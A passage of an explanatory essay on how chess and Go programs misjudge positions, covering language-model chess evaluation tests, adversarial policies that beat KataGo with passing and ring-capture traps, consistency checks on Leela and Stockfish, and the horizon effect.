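| Kimi K2 Turbo | 3.68 | 0.95 | 3.29 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 2.54 | 2.35 | 4.00 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.77 | 7.47 | 5.59 | 2.61 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.86 | 5.17 | 7.67 | 4.76 |

These averages leave out missing answers and claims of forced checkmate. In the colour, reflection and wording tests, the two answers differed by more than three pawns (about the value of a knight) in 13.0% to 40.9% of the remaining pairs, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest.

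The models did worst when the board was turned by 180 degrees. Without pawns, this doesn't change the value of a position, but no model's evaluations of the original and turned positions were within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of pairs. The models often misread the turned board. In 818 answers, they rejected a legal position by wrongly claiming that one side had more than one king. They were also unreliable at rejecting illegal positions, with rates ranging from 44.2% (DeepSeek Chat) to 96.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

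The test with positions one move apart is the closest to a sacrifice, because a single move can greatly change the value while barely changing the text. But Hu and colleagues compared only the size of the change, so a model could react in the wrong direction without penalty.

False claims of forced mate could also lead to sacrifices, since a player who expects to force mate has no reason to keep the queen. In positions with only one legal move, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed a forced mate in 297 of 437 numerical answers, and GPT-5.1 did so in 2 of 497. Stockfish found no forced mate in any of these positions at the depth used, but a deeper search later found some.

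Hu and colleagues asked each question only once, so they couldn't measure how much a model's answers vary by chance. Five of the six models also answered without reasoning first. The errors may be smaller in newer models or in models that have time to reason.

### How to count unsound sacrifices

Legal moves, puzzle scores and consistent evaluations are indirect evidence about sacrifices. A network can play only legal moves and still give up its queen for nothing, and an evaluation that is wrong by three pawns may make a sacrifice look worse instead of better. The masters' review shows that a strong network without search sometimes gives up material unsoundly, but it doesn't show a general preference for doing so.

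ChessBench already contains the data for a direct test. A researcher could select positions in which giving up the queen cuts the win percentage from above 50 to below 10, and count how often a network gives up the queen. If the network has learned a bias toward queen sacrifices, it should make these bad ones more often than other moves that lose just as much.

To test whether human results cause the preference, the researcher could train two copies of the network on the same positions from grandmaster games, one using who won each game and the other using Stockfish's values. If the flaw arises because grandmasters mostly choose good sacrifices, the first copy should give up its queen unsoundly more often than the second.

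## How does an opponent find the mistake that a strong program will make?

Researchers can find a fault nobody suspects by freezing the program (the victim), training a second program (the adversarial policy, or adversary) to beat it, and studying how the second one wins. An adversary trained this way beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program open to the public, in 97% of games, although the adversary itself played like a beginner. Counting unsound queen sacrifices, by contrast, helps only if a researcher already suspects that fault.

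### How much a perfect opponent could gain

The exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma,\pi) - v.$$

Here $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average result that an opponent with strategy $\sigma$ gets against $\pi$, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The number $v$ is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. The best response is the strategy that reaches the maximum.

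Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Perfect play breaks even in this game, so $v$ is 0.

| Opponent always chooses | Wins | Loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Paper | 50% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

The best response is to choose paper every time, so the player's exploitability is 0.3. Mixing the three options cannot do better, because it yields an average of the numbers in the last column.

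Any opponent's average result against a player is a lower bound on that player's exploitability. An opponent who tosses a coin to choose between rock and paper averages 0.1, so the player's exploitability is at least 0.1. An opponent who always chooses scissors loses on average, but that doesn't show how much paper could gain. Similarly, however many matches a program wins against ordinary opponents, those wins don't show how much a different opponent could gain against it.

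In principle, a computer could find the best response to a fixed chess or Go program by working backwards from finished games. The value of a position $s$ to the opponent is

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if the opponent is to move,} \\ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,V(s_a) & \text{if the program is to move,} \end{cases}$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The second line differs from minimax because it uses the moves the program would actually make, including its mistakes. But the calculation needs the program's choice in every position the opponent could steer towards. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, put the number of possible Go positions at about $10^{172}$, and even chess, which has far fewer, has too many. Exact calculation works only for some much smaller games.

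Methods that train a program for low exploitability from the start also typically do not scale to games with complex sets of moves, as Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training runs don't meet the conditions of the proof.

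An opponent's results give a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If draws are impossible and the players take each colour equally often, $v$ is 0 and an opponent with win rate $w$ averages $2w - 1$ per game. If an adversary wins 97% of its games, the program's exploitability is therefore at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

### Earlier attacks on robots and on AlphaZero

Adam Gleave and five co-authors introduced adversarial policies in 2020, using simulated robots. According to Wang and colleagues, this work attacked policies that were weaker than people at their tasks, and an adversary could often win by making the victim change its movements slightly. It was unclear whether a similar attack would work against a program much better than any human.

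Poker researchers already used a method called local best response to find lower bounds on a program's exploitability. It looks a short way ahead and then judges the position by a simple rule made for poker. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues (2022) replaced that rule with a neural network trained on the games it plays, and combined it with a search that uses the victim's policy. This made the method usable in other games.

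In Go, their learned opponent beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy played without search. When the copy used 800 visits (simulations of Monte Carlo tree search) per move, the opponent still won 65%. The copy belonged to a private company and had never played KataGo or a person, so its strength is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues estimated it indirectly through two weaker programs and the professional Lee Sedol, and the estimates ranged from roughly the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above the best. The result was strong evidence that self-play leaves weaknesses, but it didn't show whether a clearly superhuman program would have them too.

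### Training an adversary against KataGo

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They estimate that its network alone plays like a weak professional and that, with more than 128 visits per move, it plays better than any human.

The adversary could only make legal moves. During training and play, it could run KataGo's network on any position and use the output, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. KataGo did not learn during the attack. Anyone who can download a program has at least this much access to it.

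Wang and colleagues trained the adversary as follows.

1. Start with a small network filled with random numbers. Evaluating a position with it takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's largest network in the experiment needs.
2. Play against an early version of KataGo that does not search. Learn only from the positions in which the adversary is to move, because the aim is to beat KataGo and not to copy it.
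3. Once the adversary wins more than half its games, switch to a later version of KataGo. Its developers have published versions from the whole of its training.
4. After reaching the strongest version, let KataGo search more and more before each move.

A random network loses nearly every game against even a modest opponent, so it would learn very little from results alone. The adversary uses KataGo's training method, which also makes the network predict details such as which player will control each point of the board, and the network can learn to make those predictions from lost games.

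The adversary also needed a different kind of search. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense in self-play because the opponent is the same program. Because the adversary plays against KataGo, its search instead picks KataGo's moves at random, with the probabilities that KataGo's network gives.

Suppose a trap wins unless the victim plays one particular reply, and the victim's network gives that reply a probability of 5%. The adversary's search uses the network's probabilities to predict the victim's replies, so it values the trap at 0.95. An ordinary search would come to favor the correct reply and value the trap near 0. Joshi's modified search for handicap chess has a similar effect, but it weakens the imagined opponent in a general way, while the adversary's search copies the weaknesses of a particular program.

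The adversary's search approximates KataGo as a player that doesn't look ahead. A more accurate variant runs KataGo's own search on each of its imagined turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues tried the variant on five positions where the adversary had been winning against KataGo at a million visits per move but then made a mistake. The variant found the right move in all five, and the imagined KataGo needed from 10 to 100,000 visits. The measured win rates are therefore probably lower than a better-informed opponent could achieve.

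### The passing attack and the dispute about scoring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. The stones never move, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more points wins. In these games White received 6.5 extra points because Black moves first.

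The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It fenced off one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, scattered a few stones inside KataGo's area and passed. When KataGo passed as well, the game ended and KataGo lost.

KataGo lost because of how a computer counts the score. Under the rules of these games, an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The opponent's scattered stones touched most of the empty space in KataGo's area, so that space counted for nobody. KataGo could have captured the stones easily if it had played on. Two people playing the same game would agree that the stones could not escape capture, remove them and declare KataGo the winner.

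*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players therefore doubted whether this was a real exploit. The objection is partly fair, because the attack is no evidence that KataGo misunderstands the game as people play it. But Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo was trained on many sets of rules, of which these computer rules were the most common, and that the network receives the rules as part of its input. They had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass like a human player.

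KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by about 135 points, but it was one move from losing by about 86. An older version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game even to an opponent that placed its stones at random and passed whenever passing would win.

A more serious limitation is that the attack works well only when the victim hardly searches. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. Modeling KataGo's own search, which takes more compute, raised the win rate back to 88%, but it was only 8% when KataGo used 16 visits.

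Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand so that it couldn't pass while the result was still open. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. They trained a new adversary against that version, and it learned to capture a large part of KataGo's stones instead. Captured stones leave the board under any scoring rules, so the critics' objection does not apply to this attack.

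The patch could have undermined this argument because it sometimes forced KataGo to play in corners where whichever player moves first loses stones and the right decision is to pass. In a separate training run, an adversary learned to set up such corners, and it lost to KataGo once the patch was removed. The adversary that captures KataGo's stones still won without the patch. It won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program and 95.7% against the patched one, with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move in both cases.

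### A ring of stones that looks safe

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the grid form a group. The empty points next to a group are called its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

The simplified position below shows the end of the attack on a 7-by-7 board. X is KataGo, O is the adversary, and dots and letters mark empty points.

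```
.  O  O  a  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  O  b  O  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  O  O  .
```

The 16 X stones form a ring with one liberty left, at a. If it is O's turn, O can capture the whole ring by playing at a. If it is X's turn, X can save the ring by playing at b, the last liberty of the eight O stones inside. This captures those stones and gives the ring plenty of liberties. A beginner who counts liberties will see that X must play at b immediately, but KataGo rates such rings as nearly indestructible and tends to play elsewhere.

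In a full game the trap takes many more moves. The adversary first places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and closes the gaps before KataGo's search detects the coming capture. The adversary achieved this only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

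David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that this happens because the network passes information from point to point around the ring without detecting when it has returned to a point already counted. The network may therefore count the same liberties several times and greatly overestimate how many the ring has.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the network's internal numbers for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The numbers were similar up to layer 25 and clearly different in a few places in layer 26. When KataGo later trained on positions with rings, its numbers changed in the same places. This shows roughly where the network distinguishes a complete ring from a broken one, but it doesn't test whether the network counts liberties twice.

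Rings of this kind are very rare in ordinary games, so misjudging them had almost no effect on KataGo's results in training. Self-play may also have kept the mistake from being corrected, because both players use the same network, and if it rates a ring as safe, the opponent has little reason to attack it. Even the few rings that did appear may have survived for that reason, though this is conjecture and Wang and colleagues did not measure it.

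### How often the attack works, and what it costs

The adversary used only 600 visits per move in every game in the table. The last column gives the lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, assuming both sides played each colour equally often.

| KataGo's visits per move | Patch | Games | Adversary wins | Exploitability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% | 0.91 |
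| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

More search clearly helps KataGo. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, because a rate of 72% measured over 50 games is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour even on powerful home hardware, so extra search is not a practical remedy.

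Wang and colleagues tested whether a deeper search would help KataGo avoid the traps set by an older version of the adversary. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. KataGo chose a winning move in two of them at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000, so a deeper search could avoid most of these traps.

The final adversary had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, and its traps were harder to detect. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to avoid the trap and the earliest possible capture. The average was 6.4 in 25 wins by the older adversary against a KataGo that searched far less. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions that it had lost at a million visits, and it chose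 a losing move in all five. In effect, the adversary had learned to place the refutation just beyond the point where KataGo's search stops and relies on its network.

Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best when its own search used between 128 and 600 visits per move, and searching more may have hurt it. This fits a program that wins by exploiting one weakness well.

An attack like this would mean little if it took as much computation as training a better Go program. Wang and colleagues measured the computation by the number of days it would take one V100, a graphics processor.

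| Program | Training cost in V100 days | Share of KataGo's cost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, strongest version attacked | At least 15,881 | 100% |
| Adversary that wins by passing | 20.4 | 0.13% |
| Ring adversary, early version | 749.6 | 4.7% |
| Ring adversary, later version | 1,206.2 | 7.6% |
| Ring adversary, final version | 2,223.2 | 14.0% |

The early version already won about 65% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and the later version won 94%. Most of the remaining compute went to training against a KataGo that searched longer and longer, so each game took more compute to play. The final version played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total.

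KataGo's developers have since trained it on ring positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a ring attack that still won 56% of games against a retrained version at 65,536 visits.

### Beginners beat the adversary, and people can copy it

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to novices. One of Wang's co-authors, who was new to the game, played it once with each colour and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put it on the public Go server KGS, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month and earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. These results slightly understate the adversary's strength, because its search still assumed that human opponents would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much.

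KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat beginners, but beginners beat the adversary, a program that beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues looked for such a circle on purpose, because an adversary that also beat strong human players might only have shown that they had found a way to train a good Go program with less compute.

The same adversary won some games against programs it had never played before. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports a win rate of 6.1% (8 of 132 games) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move, and 3.5% (5 of 142) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never win at these settings, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

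The attack does not work against every version of KataGo. An adversary trained against the strongest network did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a very early and much weaker one. KataGo seems to have lost some weaknesses and gained others as it grew stronger.

A person can use the attack far more effectively than the adversary program can. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without any computer help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. He also won after giving it 3, 5 and 9 free stones at the start. A professional given nine free stones would beat almost any human or program. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players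 have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

These games are important evidence that the mistake is a general one, because a person won against several programs by following a plan. A program trained for a million games against one victim might only have memorised an odd sequence of moves that happens to work. Nobody seems to have exploited this weakness before, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it to study. People had no reason to build rings until a program won that way.

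### Adding one or two meaningless stones

Another way to look for mistakes is to change the position instead of the opponent. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan and colleagues (2022) took positions from games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself and added one or two stones that made no real difference to either side. A good player should choose an equally good move before and after the change. Lan and colleagues searched for cases where the program instead made a mistake that even a beginner would recognise.

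When KataGo used 50 simulations per move, adding two stones could make it choose a losing move in 58% of the games. Amateur players checked the examples and agreed in 90% of cases that the program's move was obviously worse. The added stones could mislead the network both on its own and combined with search, though 50 simulations is a small search for KataGo.

Wang and colleagues question whether adding pointless stones to a position counts as an attack. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and the altered record implies that KataGo has just played one of those stones itself, which no opponent can make it do. Someone who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

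The criticism limits what the experiment proves about winning real games, but the experiment still shows that the network can choose very different moves in two positions that are equivalent for practical purposes. Hu and colleagues found a similar fault in language models by giving them the same chess position in two forms. To win by exploiting such a fault, an opponent still has to reach the position through legal moves, as the adversary trained against KataGo learned to do.

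### How this differs from the queen sacrifice

The ring and queen-sacrifice mistakes both come from what was rare in the training games. Grandmaster games contain few pointless queen sacrifices, and KataGo's training games seldom contained a large ring under attack, so tests on more games of the same kind reveal neither mistake.

Most of the queen sacrifices in the grandmaster record won, so a program that learns the false rule is following its data. KataGo's case is different, because there is no sign that rings won an unusual share of its games. Its network misjudged a shape it had rarely seen. If it is true that neither copy attacked the other's rings, KataGo was also like a program whose training opponents never punish a particular mistake.

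The program in the anecdote also offers its queen without being led into it, and any competent player can take it. KataGo loses its stones by failing to defend them, and only after an opponent has spent many moves preparing a position that normal play would not produce. Ordinary matches would soon expose the queen sacrifice, but KataGo could go on winning almost all of them with its weakness intact.

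A mistake about one position in a million rarely affects a program's results when positions arise by chance, but it decides most games if an opponent can steer them into that position. How easily an opponent can do this depends on the game, and Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

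## Can a modern chess engine be led into giving up material?

A modern chess engine that searches only briefly makes rare but serious mistakes, most of which disappear when it searches longer. Nobody seems to have published a repeatable way to make a full-strength engine lose material for nothing. In many cases where an engine appears to give up material by mistake, it wins the game anyway.

### Giving away pieces in a won game

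An engine that maximises its chance of winning has no reason to keep a piece it doesn't need. Suppose White has a king, queen and rook against a lone king and can choose between two moves. The estimates in the last column are invented and run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| White's move | White's material afterwards | Result against best play | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rook safe | 14 | Win | 0.9990 |
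| Let the king take the rook | 9 | Win | 0.9992 |

A king and queen can force checkmate against a lone king within ten moves, so White wins whether it keeps the rook or gives it up. The network's estimates always contain small errors, and here an error of 0.0002 makes White give up the rook, which an engine that counted pieces would have kept.

An engine can also give away material in a drawn position without affecting the outcome. A king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, so giving away one of the knights still leaves a draw against best play, but it removes the chance that a weak opponent will blunder into checkmate.

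Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains why the project prefers to score positions by their likely results. A side one pawn behind can often draw and a side two pawns behind usually loses, but going from ten pawns ahead to eleven makes no difference. The project also notes in its documentation that nobody taught the network that having more pieces is good. The network had to learn this from results, and an extra piece does not improve the result when the position is already won.

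Many chess interfaces still expect an evaluation in pawns, which makes small changes near certainty look enormous. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), that version of the engine converts its score $q$, from −1 to 1, into hundredths of a pawn by the formula

$$cp = 90\,\tan(1.5637541897\,q).$$

A score of 0.98 appears as about 23 pawns, 0.99 as 40 and 1 as 128. An apparent drop of 88 pawns, from 128 to 40, can therefore be a change of 0.01 in the expected result.

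Oliver Brausch, who wrote the engine OliThink, posted an example of an engine giving away material in the 2020 forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*. Leela was playing White against Stockfish 11, and Brausch considered the game won from move 40. By move 123 Black had only a king. Leela promoted its last pawn to a rook instead of a queen on move 135, and on move 143 it moved the rook away and let Black's king take its knight. It then took 49 moves to give checkmate with the king and rook, on move 192, although this ending never needs more than 16. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, so Leela won just before Black could have claimed one. Brausch says Leela typically gave pieces away in won endgames and played properly only when the fifty-move rule threatened the win.

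A user in another thread, *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, points out that Leela gets the same point for a quick win as for a slow one. If a win in 80 moves earned more than a win in 100, training would teach it to finish sooner. But the network may not be the only cause. A poster in Brausch's thread recalls similar play from a version of the engine Komodo that used Monte Carlo tree search, and says its makers blamed the combination of that search with endgame tablebases. A tablebase lists the correct result of every position with a small number of pieces. If the search gives every winning position the same score, the score doesn't favour the move that keeps the knight.

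Version 0.25, released in the same month as Brausch's game, added support for a network output that predicts how many moves remain. The project hoped this would shorten wins and reduce aimless moves. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the engine by default considers the length of the game only when the score is above 0.80 or below −0.80, and the adjustment is at most 0.03. That is enough to decide between two winning moves, but not to justify a large risk of a draw. The adjustment also rewards speed rather than material, so the engine may still give up its queen if that leads to a faster checkmate.

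When seven or fewer pieces remain, tablebases can show whether giving up material was harmless or a blunder. If the engine had a winning position before giving up the material and still has one afterward, the loss was harmless. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) used tablebases to study the endgame errors of two engines in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*. With more pieces on the board, the only available check is usually a longer search by another engine.

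### Sacrifices that look wrong on a piece count

AlphaZero's best-known sacrifices are harder to judge because they came while the outcome was still undecided. In several of its published games against Stockfish, it gave up a pawn or more to attack the king or to shut enemy pieces out of play, and didn't win the material back for many moves. During that time, counting pieces would make the sacrifice look like an error.

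In the 100-game match that Silver and colleagues reported in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. This is good evidence that its sacrifices generally worked against that version of Stockfish, though a sound sacrifice has to work against best play. AlphaZero couldn't search to the end of these games, so it relied on its value function, as a program with a false rule about queen sacrifices would. But AlphaZero had learned by playing itself, so when it gave up material in training, the other side could take it and try to win with it. A program that learned from grandmaster games would rarely have seen a player do this after a bad sacrifice.

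Engines also make positional sacrifices when they are ahead. In *Engine Snacks! To sac or not to sac?*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2021) says he is often amazed at how easily they do it. He cites cases in which an engine gives up a rook for a bishop or knight, a loss of two points on the usual scale, and evaluates its position as three pawns better. In another example, Leela gives up a pawn under pressure, which leaves Stockfish with no winning chances. Such a sacrifice wins nothing, but it is sound because it secures the draw.

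### How people used to beat chess computers

Before engines became too strong for it to work, people beat them by steering for positions that the search or the evaluation handled badly. In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. He later recalled that he had drifted into trouble against one of them and escaped by offering a sacrifice that it should have refused. The machine accepted because its evaluation gave more weight to the piece than to the danger that followed. The program in the queen story, by contrast, gives up material because it rates sacrifices too highly.

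A second method was to prepare a threat beyond the depth of the search, which can make an engine give up material without being forced to. For example, an engine that searches six half-moves ahead may be to move with a trapped bishop, which the opponent will capture on the sixth half-move.

1. The engine sees that it will lose the bishop, a loss of three points.
2. It finds a pawn move that attacks the opponent's queen. The opponent has to spend a move on taking the pawn, which delays the capture of the bishop by two half-moves.
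3. The capture now comes on the eighth half-move, outside the search. The engine sees only the loss of the pawn, so this line looks two points better than the first.
4. After the pawn has gone, the engine finds that the bishop is still trapped.

Programmers call this the horizon effect. Following captures to a quiet position doesn't always prevent it, because the position at the edge of the search may look quiet while the bishop is still trapped. Searching deeper helps in this example, but the engine can make the same mistake if it finds more ways to delay losing the bishop.

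Closed positions, where rows of blocked pawns keep the pieces apart, expose the same weakness over a longer period. Nothing may happen for thirty moves, so even a deep search shows little difference between a good plan and a bad one. In a fast online game in 2008, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura closed the position against Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the time. Rybka was ahead in material and overrated that lead, which it couldn't use. To avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, it made a pawn move that opened the position, and Nakamura won.

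### Comparing an engine's answers with each other

People can check whether a program's evaluations agree with each other, even if it plays better than any human and they can't check every evaluation. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested Leela in four ways.

- They swapped the two sides' pieces and the player to move, which should not change that player's chances.
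- They rotated or reflected positions without pawns or castling, where direction makes no difference.
- They compared the evaluation before and after a player's only legal move. The player had no choice, so the expected result should stay the same.
- They compared the evaluation before and after the move that Leela itself recommended. If the move is best, the expected result should hardly change.

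Three of the tests used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so the tests of rotations and reflections used 200,000 randomly generated ones with the same four pieces on each side. Leela searched 400 positions before each evaluation. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have agreed differed by more than a given amount on the scale from −1 to 1.

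| Test | More than 0.1 | More than 0.5 | More than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 6.1% | 0.09% | Under 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |
| Only legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 0.07% | Under 0.01% | 0% |

A gap of 0.5 is a quarter of the distance between a certain loss and a certain win. Such gaps were rare, but some were severe. In one master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After the move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now deliver checkmate.

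The test of recommended moves is the most relevant to unsound sacrifices, because it can expose an engine's own blunders. About 120 of the 400,000 positions had a gap above 0.5. If a game contained 30 positions like the ones tested, a gap that large would turn up in roughly one of every 110 games. A gap doesn't prove that the move was bad, because the earlier evaluation may have been too optimistic about a position where every move lost.

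More search made the evaluations much more consistent. The next table gives the results for recommended moves.

| Positions searched | More than 0.1 | More than 0.5 | More than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 32.9% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | Under 0.01% | 0% |

Searching the first hundred positions removed most of the large gaps. Improvement was slower after that. Between 400 and 3,200 positions, each doubling of the search removed about 40% of the gaps above 0.1. An engine in a serious match searches far more than 3,200 positions, so these failure rates are weak evidence of how it plays at full strength.

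Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures. They started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and kept those whose evaluations changed most when the board was turned 180 degrees. They then swapped pieces between these positions, made small random changes and repeated the process. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.75 in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.01% for random positions. A second run gave 0.2%, so both runs found more large failures than random sampling, but the rate varied. The method could place pieces anywhere, whereas an opponent would have to reach such a position through legal moves.

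The tests also found inconsistencies in Stockfish 15.1. To match Leela's strength at 400 positions per move, Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions with its neural network and 4.1 million with its older handwritten evaluation. The two engines' failure rates aren't directly comparable, because Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as its advantage is large enough, while Leela does so only when it finds a forced checkmate.

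### Which failures remain after a deeper search?

Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. They change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Méndez and colleagues applied it to Stockfish in 2023. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, the study used more than 40,000 positions and found noticeable deviations in every kind of test.

In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated the work and confirmed the original results, but questioned what those results meant. The original study let Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead, a depth that four titled players interviewed by Martin and colleagues all considered too low for any purpose. Many of the study's positions were also random or came from checkmate problems.

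In these tests, two evaluations $x$ and $y$ in hundredths of a pawn count as consistent if they satisfy either condition:

$$|x-y| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|} \le \delta.$$

The second condition excludes differences that don't matter. Evaluations of 10 and 11 pawns differ by a pawn, but both indicate an easy win, and the second fraction is only about 0.05. At a depth of ten half-moves, swapping the sides gave inconsistent evaluations in 30.9% of the original positions under the strictest limits ($\varepsilon = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$) and in 10.5% under the loosest ($\varepsilon = 100$, $\delta = 0.5$).

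On the original positions, searching deeper raised the failure rate for swapped sides by an average of 6.9 percentage points. When Martin and colleagues used only positions from real games, however, searching to a depth of 20 lowered it by 7.7 points. They then tested 21,000 positions from Lichess games at that depth. Reflected positions failed in an average of 3.4% of cases across the different limits on the allowed difference, and hardly ever when the limit was above 0.3 pawns.

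A deeper search can occasionally make an engine's evaluations less consistent. Stockfish evaluated a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, and the same position with the sides swapped. The two evaluations agreed at depth 19, but at depth 20 it put the player to move 0.66 pawns ahead in the original and the same player 2.17 pawns ahead in the swapped version. The evaluations stayed close from depth 25 onwards.

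Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists legal moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, and the order affects which moves Stockfish searches first and which it searches less deeply. When they modified Stockfish to list the moves in matching order for both positions, most of the differences disappeared. They conclude that the inconsistencies are a normal effect of the search and not a programming error.

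Martin and colleagues also gave Stockfish up to 15 minutes on each of 200 realistic positions, and found that every pair of evaluations eventually agreed and stayed in agreement. They say that every position has a search depth beyond which this happens, but 200 positions aren't enough to establish this for chess in general, especially for positions chosen by an opponent.

Agreement also doesn't mean the evaluations are correct. A network that overrates every position in which it has given up its queen will usually overrate the reflected positions too. It can even pass the test of recommended moves if its evaluation stays high after the queen is gone. In Go, KataGo could likewise misjudge a ring of stones and its mirror image by the same amount. These tests are good at finding erratic evaluations, but they can miss consistent errors like the one exploited by an adversary trained against KataGo.

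### Why a lost queen is easier to foresee than a lost ring

Chess engines may be harder to attack than Go programs because a short search reveals most material losses. If an engine leaves its queen where a pawn can take it, the capture is one half-move away. Any search that includes the opponent's reply will find the capture, and any evaluation that has learned the value of a queen will immediately score the resulting position much lower.

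The ring in Go gives much less warning. KataGo's last chance to save it often comes several moves before the capture, and during those moves its network still predicts that the ring will survive.

Go also offers about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with 35 in chess. Searching every sequence of four half-moves would reach about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Both kinds of program skip most sequences, but a Go program has to skip far more. In chess, a good computer reaches a depth of 30 half-moves within a few seconds, according to one of the players interviewed by Martin and colleagues.

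This explanation is plausible for simple losses, such as a queen left where a pawn can take it. It is weaker for a trapped piece, a slow attack on the king or a closed position, where the loss may be many moves away. It also doesn't apply if the engine's evaluation contains a false rule that outweighs the loss of the queen.

The type of search also matters. Stockfish uses a form of alpha-beta search, which covers short sequences fairly thoroughly. Leela and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search, which may hardly look at a move if the network gives it a low probability. The Leela project says its engine is known to miss relatively shallow tactics for such a strong player. An early review, *Leela Chess Zero: AlphaZero for the PC*, describes an extreme case in which Leela solved 41 of 100 basic tactical positions, while a fairly weak conventional engine solved 94. Leela has improved enormously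 since then, so the scores don't reflect its present strength, but they show that even in chess a program can miss losses only a few moves away.

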